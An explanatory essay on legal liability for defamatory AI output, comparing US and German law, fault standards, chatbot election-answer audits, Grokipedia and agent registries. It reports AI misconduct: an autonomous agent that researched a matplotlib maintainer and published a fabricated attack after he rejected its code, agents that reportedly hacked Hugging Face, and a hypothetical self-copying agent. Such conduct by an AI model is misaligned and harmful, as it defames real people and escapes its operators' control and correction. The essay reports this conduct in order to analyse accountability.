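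*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) discusses a University of Tennessee coach's lawsuit about a person's liability for AI-generated content. Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is normally liable for publishing it again, so Riehl could have been liable if he had printed ChatGPT's summary without checking it.

Fault is also easier to prove against a user who publishes an AI-generated statement than against the AI company, because the user read the statement before passing it on. Quinn Emanuel notes that a log of prompts and answers may show exactly what the user knew. A warning that protects the AI company could count against a user who was told the answer might be false and published it anyway.

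A person who posts AI text online, unlike a printed newspaper, might still have a defence under Section 230, which protects a website's users as well as its owner when another provider supplied the information. If the AI company counts as that provider, someone who merely copied an answer into a post could argue that only the company is liable. To reject that argument, a court would have to find that the user helped to create the falsehood, perhaps through prompts.

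### Fault when no employee saw the sentence

In American defamation law, fault depends on what somebody knew, or should have known, about a particular statement. When a newspaper prints a false accusation, lawyers can ask the reporter whom she called and the editor why he believed her. No employee chooses or even sees the words when a chatbot produces such an accusation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel doubts that it makes sense to say a language model knows its next word is false. The chatbot company's engineers know that some answers will be false, but not which ones.

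This leaves three main ways to hold the company responsible. A court could find it liable only after someone has told it about a specific falsehood, only if it designed its system carelessly, or regardless of how careful it was.

American law comes closest to its usual test when someone has notified the company about a particular statement, because the company then knows about it. A complaint to a newspaper usually comes too late to prove fault, since courts consider what the publisher knew when it published. But a chatbot publishes its answer again every time someone asks. If the builder complains in March and the chatbot repeats the accusation in April, the company knew about it before the April publication. Starbuck's letters may matter for this reason.

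A notice requirement does not help people harmed before the first complaint, however, and the company has to decide whom to believe. A real fraudster could complain that a true report of his conviction was false, and a cautious company might block his name. Complaints should therefore include evidence, such as a court record, and the company should have to investigate them. The Munich publishers' experience also suggests that a complaint should count as notice when it reaches any address the company gives for complaints. Otherwise, a company could delay notice by sending people from one form to another.

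Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in his article *Large Libel Models?* that a company that ignores notice of a specific falsehood may be reckless. He also argued that private people who can prove losses should be able to sue over negligent design. For example, a company might be negligent if it did not make its system check that quotations were real. This would not require anyone at the company to have seen the particular statement, just as a carmaker can be negligent about brakes without having seen the car that crashed. Volokh refers readers to the article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*.

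The judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for such cases in 1947. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a year that accuse named private people of crimes, and one in a thousand is false. If one in 50 of these 10,000 false accusations causes a loss of $20,000, the total is $4 million. A check that caught 80% of them would prevent losses of $3.2 million. If it cost five cents an answer, or $500,000 in all, leaving it out would look negligent.

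The calculation changes if the check also blocks true answers. If it stopped one true accusation in ten, it would withhold about a million accurate answers a year, some of them from people about to hire a fraudster. A court would have to estimate the monetary value of that harm and include it in *B* along with the cost of computing.

Goldman objects in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that comparing a company with its industry raises questions of fact that are expensive to resolve. The parties would have to argue about what the industry is, what its standards are and whether the company should have adopted a newer method. The cost could push companies to settle weak claims. The test can also be too lenient. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led its industry, but a whole industry can be careless. Hand himself made this point in 1932, when he held tugboat owners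 liable for not carrying radios even though few of their competitors had them.

Strict liability would avoid these arguments by making the company pay for any false and damaging statement, however careful it had been. This was once the ordinary rule for newspapers. In 1908 an English newspaper published a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was in France with a woman who was not his wife. The character was supposed to be fictional, but a real barrister had the same name. The barrister sued and won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the verdict in 1910, although the newspaper said it had never heard of him. An AI system causes much the same injury when it invents a crime and attaches it to a real person's name.

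Supporters of strict liability can argue that the victim is innocent and that the company earns money from the system. The company can also spread the cost of errors among its customers, as it already does with the cost of computing. Strict liability would encourage the company to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and the victim would not have to pay experts to examine the model.

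The objection to strict liability is that people would lose true information as well as false. A publisher that must pay for every mistake has a reason to avoid even true accusations if it cannot prove them. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in 1974, when it stopped states from imposing defamation liability without fault, at least for statements on matters of public interest. AI companies could respond to strict liability by refusing to discuss named people, much as OpenAI did when it blocked Brian Hood's name. A voter who asked about a candidate's real criminal conviction would then get no answer. Benesch suggests that courts are reluctant to penalise hallucinations partly because doing so could amount to strict liability.

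An algorithm has no convictions to express, as the Munich judges would presumably reply, but readers still have an interest in receiving accurate information, whoever or whatever composed it. The free-speech objection is therefore a good reason not to award damages without fault. It is a much weaker reason to let a company keep repeating a specific statement that a court has found false, because readers gain nothing from hearing it again. American courts would do well to combine damages for negligence or ignored notice with narrow orders of the Munich kind. They have traditionally been reluctant to forbid speech in defamation cases, but many now allow such an order once a court has found the statement false.

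### One accusation in three places

Suppose the builder is a private person, and a customer cancels a $30,000 contract after reading about his invented fraud conviction. The outcome of his lawsuit depends on where she read the claim and which country he sues in.

| Where the accusation appeared | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | The publisher is liable if it was negligent | The court can forbid repetition without fault, and award damages if the publisher was at fault |
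| AI summary in a search engine | Liability is uncertain, because of Section 230 and the need to prove fault | The Munich ruling would support an order against repetition |
| Private chat | The same uncertainty, plus the question of whether the reader should have believed it | Probably the same as for a summary, but no court has decided this in the cases above |

The newspaper is the easiest defendant to hold liable in both countries. An American jury could find it negligent to print an AI draft about a conviction without calling the court, and the cancelled contract proves a loss. Such cases can be expensive. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million against The New York Times for wrongly reporting that a college basketball player had been at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to The Game Nashville's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026). In Germany the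 newspaper would have to prove the conviction, and it could not. The laws that hold a responsible editor liable for criminal content might also apply.

If the accusation appeared in a search summary, an American court would first have to decide whether Section 230 applies. The builder would have a good argument that it does not if none of the linked pages mentioned a conviction, because no other provider would have supplied the claim. He would then have to prove that the design was negligent or that the company had ignored a complaint before the customer searched. A German court following the Munich judges would compare the summary with the linked pages and treat the invented conviction as the search company's own statement. The builder would also have GDPR rights, which the two publishers lacked because they were companies.

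If the customer reads the accusation in a private chat, that alone counts as publication in either country, provided that the builder did not type the question himself. But if she cancels without giving a reason, he may never learn what the chatbot told her. If she does explain, he could use her saved conversation as evidence. An American company would ask what warnings she saw and whether she had doubts. Her decision to cancel would help the builder because she probably believed the accusation if she acted on it, but the company could still argue that a reasonable reader would have checked.

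The Munich reasoning should also apply to a chat, because a chatbot answers in its own words and its provider controls the system. Part of it would fit even better, since a chatbot that answers without searching has no linked pages for its provider to blame. However, the builder would find it harder to check compliance with an order not to repeat the accusation, because he cannot see other people's conversations and his own tests could miss the accusation if the chatbot still made it, but rarely.

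Even a builder with a strong claim may not sue, because a lawsuit that requires expert evidence about a language model could easily cost more than his $30,000 contract. Brian Hood dropped his plan to sue OpenAI mainly because of the expense, according to a 2024 Canberra Times report that 報新聞 cites.

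## Chatbots and autonomous agents that publish without an editor

The builder's best case would be against a newspaper, because somebody there chose to print the accusation. Nobody makes that choice about individual chatbot answers, or about many of the posts that AI agents publish. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as fixing software or running a blog. The company behind a chatbot is known, though people disagree about what it should be responsible for. Outsiders may be unable to find anyone responsible for an agent.

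### Does an AI company edit its chatbot?

AI companies make many decisions that resemble an editor's. They select the text their models learn from and write rules for how the models should behave, which OpenAI publishes as its Model Spec and Anthropic as a constitution. People or other AI systems then grade sample answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. A company can also give its model standing instructions that accompany every question. Anthropic changed Claude's instructions before the November 2026 American midterm elections to improve its replies to people seeking voting advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report.

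OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes how the company arranged for ChatGPT to display voting information from the organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. This decision is even more like a newspaper's, since a news editor also chooses which agency to buy copy from. Users cannot make these decisions, and when they challenge an answer, they do not change what the chatbot tells the next person.

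Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the product instead of the training. They argue that Google's AI Overviews, which rewrite what they find, are more like a newspaper that chooses its own words than a telephone company that carries other people's. Google would be liable for mistakes if it hired people to write the summaries, they say, and using software instead should not change that. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

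The objection is that an editor approves sentences, while an AI company only makes some sentences more likely than others. In NPR's test, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. The companies had evidently trained them to refuse, but four supplied lists after two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was in a hurry.

Like an AI company, the editor-in-chief of a large newspaper sets policy and reads only a fraction of what is published. She is still responsible for the rest, and Swedish law treats her as having known what it said. An AI company therefore cannot escape responsibility just because its staff did not read an answer. But a reporter wrote each article the editor skips, and a subeditor probably read it. Either of them can call her about a risky sentence and explain it afterwards, while nobody at an AI company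 can do this for a chatbot's answer.

Live broadcasting is a closer comparison. Britain's Defamation Act 1996 does not treat the broadcaster of a live programme as the publisher of a guest's statement if the broadcaster had no effective control over the guest. An AI company cannot predict each answer its chatbot gives, just as a broadcaster cannot predict what a caller to a phone-in will say. But the company built the system and can test it for months before release, so it has far more control than the broadcaster.

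An AI company edits its chatbot's general behaviour but not its individual sentences. It should be responsible for what its policies can change, such as how often the chatbot is wrong about a subject and whether it keeps repeating a known falsehood. The company deserves less blame for a single error that no reasonable test would have found, though it may still owe the victim a correction. A business that builds its own chatbot on the company's model, with its own instructions and sources, takes on part of this responsibility. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer.

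### Reading every answer, or a sample

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose each receives ten answers a week, each 200 words long, and a human reader gets through 240 words a minute. Reading every answer once would take

1.2 billion × 10 × 200 ÷ 240 = 10 billion minutes a week.

Having editors read a chatbot's answers before users see them would be full-time work for about 4.2 million people. Checking one claim in each answer, at two minutes a claim, would take another 10 million people. The estimate is probably low, since OpenAI was already handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Users would also have to wait for their answers while a stranger read their questions, including medical ones.

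Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous AI summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The estimate wrongly assumes that every search produces a summary, and they acknowledge that most of the errors are harmless. The error rate is more useful than the total because a company can measure it without reading every summary.

The number of answers a company must check depends on how precise it wants to be, and hardly at all on how many answers the chatbot gives. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about

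n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e².

Estimating an error rate near 14% with a margin of one percentage point requires a sample of about 4,600 answers. At 20 minutes each, 39 people could check them in a week, which OpenAI could easily afford.

Random sampling works badly for rare errors. If checkers find no invented convictions in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would have to check about three million answers and find none. A company should therefore also use software to pick out risky answers, such as those that connect a named person with a crime. If one in a thousand of these is false, checking 5,000 should turn up about five. The software would miss some accusations, but checkers would spend their time on answers where an error could lead to someone losing a job.

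### A test of answers to voters

Elections suit an audit because the questions have official answers. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The testers took most of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording reflected what people search for. The day before the election, NPR reported on the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

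Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives several error rates from October. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit from September, defined bad answers more broadly and found more of them.

| Test | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting rules and logistics | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
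| Innovating for the Public Good, voting rules and logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| ISD, general questions in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| ISD, general questions in English | Could meaningfully mislead a voter | 12% |

The 5.9% matters more than the 13.9% because it covers errors that could make someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and a correction after the election could not restore a vote lost that way.

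The products also differed greatly on voting questions, with Claude wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of the work through its programming interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar answers. An auditor could avoid this dispute by testing the product that voters use.

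A chatbot's error rate should also be compared with the alternatives. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. That is a fair defence of chatbots' errors about propaganda but a poor one for errors about registration deadlines, because election offices publish the right date and a chatbot could link to it.

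Choosing a reliable source does not guarantee a reliable answer. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that chatbots produced for addresses across the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships for trusted election information, but ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

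### Holding a company to an error rate

A regulator, or a council for AI companies, could set a maximum error rate for a class of questions. An independent auditor would test each chatbot on a fresh sample of those questions. A company whose chatbot exceeded the limit would have to fix the problem or refer people to an official page instead of answering. If it did neither, it would pay a fine. Page Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, similarly argues that AI systems that cannot get simple facts right should not provide them.

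This would put responsibility on the people who decide how much to test, which sources to use and when to release a model, and avoid making a moral crumple zone of a junior reviewer who has no say in those decisions. But a company could meet the limit by refusing difficult questions. In the voting test, 32% of answers to Spanish questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Audits should report refusals as well as false statements, because otherwise a chatbot that often failed Spanish speakers could still score well.

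A good result also applies only to what was tested. Jing uses the term "standing substitution" for treating a genuine pass on a limited test as proof of something broader. If a chatbot passed an October audit of its answers about voting deadlines, that would not show that it was reliable about candidates' records, or even about deadlines after its next update.

A low error rate also doesn't help the person whom a rare error harms. Schneier and Sanders mention the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing in Ontario because a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. An error limit should therefore supplement individual complaints and lawsuits, not replace them.

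### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

An AI system can also write permanent public pages faster than anyone can read them. In October 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX) launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can propose changes, but Grok reviews them.

On Wikipedia, volunteers write the articles, and a public history records every change and the account that made it. Since March 2026 the English edition has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for tidying their own prose and for translation. Whoever saves an edit is responsible for it, including any AI-generated text. Programs that edit automatically usually need prior approval, and each must have a human operator who is responsible for what it does. Administrators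 can block a program that causes problems.

Wikipedia's system is weaker when someone suffers harm, because most editors use pseudonyms and the worst penalty is a ban. In 2005 the American journalist John Seigenthaler learned that for four months his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. An IP address in the page history eventually led to the author, who said he had meant the claim as a joke. Section 230 protected Wikipedia's owner, and Seigenthaler did not sue.

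If Grokipedia published a made-up conviction for the builder, he would know to sue xAI, which would struggle to argue that someone else had provided the words. But he could probably get the claim corrected faster on Wikipedia, where a volunteer who found no record of the conviction could delete the sentence within minutes. On Grokipedia, the system that wrote the accusation would also review his objection. xAI could fix this by letting people appeal to a human editor, who would have to read only the disputed passages.

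### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept from outside programmers. They had received so many poor submissions made with AI tools that matplotlib required each submission to involve a human who understood the code. Shambaugh described what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

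In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The change was for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which maintainers had set aside for beginners to learn from. Shambaugh closed the submission because it came from an AI agent.

The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work, searched the internet for personal information about him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and claimed he had rejected the code because he feared AI would replace him. He says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the attack in the discussion of its code and wrote a second post advising readers to "fight back". It later published an apology but left the attack online.

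Shambaugh replied on his own blog, but he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then published its article with the invented quotations. Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica admitted the error because it had a reputation to protect and its readers knew whom to blame, while the agent was under no such pressure.

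### What the operator admitted

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to Shambaugh, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents with little supervision, and it used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog frequently. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

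An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called its soul document, which the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. It also included more crudely worded instructions to be decent to people and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no order to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

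The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. The agent's GitHub activity ran for 59 hours, day and night, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it a message at any point. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which probably destroyed the best evidence.

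Even by the operator's own account, this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The operator could not have predicted the post, but could have made the agent wait for approval before publishing, which would have taken a few minutes a day. Instead, the operator told a program with a combative personality to write about its dealings with real people without asking first.

Shambaugh had few remedies. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record, much as a journal keeps a retracted paper. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. His most effective remedy was his own reply. He already knew how such agents worked and had hours to spend on it that day, but many people in his position would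 lack that knowledge and time.

He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub hand over the account details. American courts generally require some evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Much of the post was speculation about his motives, which a court might treat as opinion, so he would probably have had to rely on the invented details. Even then, the account details might have led only to a disposable email address.

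### Registering agents and their operators

A register of agents would give someone like Shambaugh a person to contact. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project that November. The service is meant to help people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as the domain name system and security certificates help them verify who runs a website. For the register to work, websites would have to turn away unregistered agents, but an agent that posts through an ordinary account can pass for a person. An operator could also pay someone else to register, much as some German newspapers appointed editors whose role was to go to prison. Wikipedia's rule for automated editing has a better chance of working because volunteers watch for unapproved programs and can block them.

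*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a register for AI systems that write scientific papers. It would work alongside ORCID, which has given more than 25 million identification numbers to human researchers. Each AI author would get a permanent number and a public record of its model, version, creation date and human operator. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID number to create the record. If an AI author's paper contained fabricated data, a journal could look up the number and find the person responsible.

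This would work well for honest operators. It could also help journals apply their ban on AI authors, because their software could reject any paper that declared such a number. But that gives less honest operators a good reason not to declare one. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that AI identities have already obtained identifiers meant for humans. One fictitious researcher, Rachel, published more than a dozen papers and received an invitation to review someone else's. A person can register with ORCID by confirming an email address, so an operator might be no easier to find than Rathbun's. The proposal would be stronger if a university or employer had to vouch for the operator, though this would exclude independent researchers.

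### Duties for hosts and operators

A website that hosts an agent's posts is often easier to find than the agent's operator. Shambaugh wants platforms to help enforce rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners. English libel law already has a procedure that would suit many of these cases. To keep its legal protection for an anonymous post, a website must forward a complaint to the author within 48 hours. The author then has five days to agree to removal or supply a name and address. The website passes those details on only with the author's consent or under a court order. If the author does not reply, the website removes the post.

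An agent could answer a complaint about its own post, so the website would need to require a reply from a human. The website should also preserve the account's records and leave a notice in place of a removed post. An operator could avoid these measures by using a server in a country with weaker rules. Hosts might also remove truthful posts to save themselves trouble, so the author needs a chance to object.

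Making operators liable for the agents they launch would give them a reason to supervise those agents. Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for the person or organisation that deploys it. An operator whose agent publishes something would then be in the same position as a newspaper that prints a news agency's copy. Where the law requires fault, an operator who lets an agent write about named people without reading the result should usually be considered negligent.

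American law on this is unsettled. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for AI safety, although experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make companies liable when their AI agents hack into other people's systems. The bill would not have helped Shambaugh, whose complaint was about a blog post rather than hacking.

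Liability also requires a defendant. On 16 November California sued OpenAI after about 700 of its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Lopez observes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez also imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays the rent with money only the agent controls. Nobody has documented such an agent, but operator liability would not stop one. The company renting out the server could still switch it off, so hosts' duties would matter most in this case.

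### Anonymity

All of these measures make it harder to publish anonymously, which people have good reasons to do, for instance to expose an employer or criticise a dangerous government. A dissident who uses AI to disguise her writing style needs as much protection as one who does not. A central register of names would also be a tempting target for hackers and governments, and the leak of reviewers' identities from OpenReview shows how quickly confidential names can become public.

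The rules could protect her by letting anyone who reads and approves each item before it appears stay anonymous on the same terms as any other writer, even if AI wrote every word. Someone who lets an agent publish unread posts would have to give their name to the host or another trusted body, which would release it only under a court order. An operator could falsely claim to have approved everything, but that would mean admitting to having read the attack and chosen to publish it, which would make a libel case much easier to prove.
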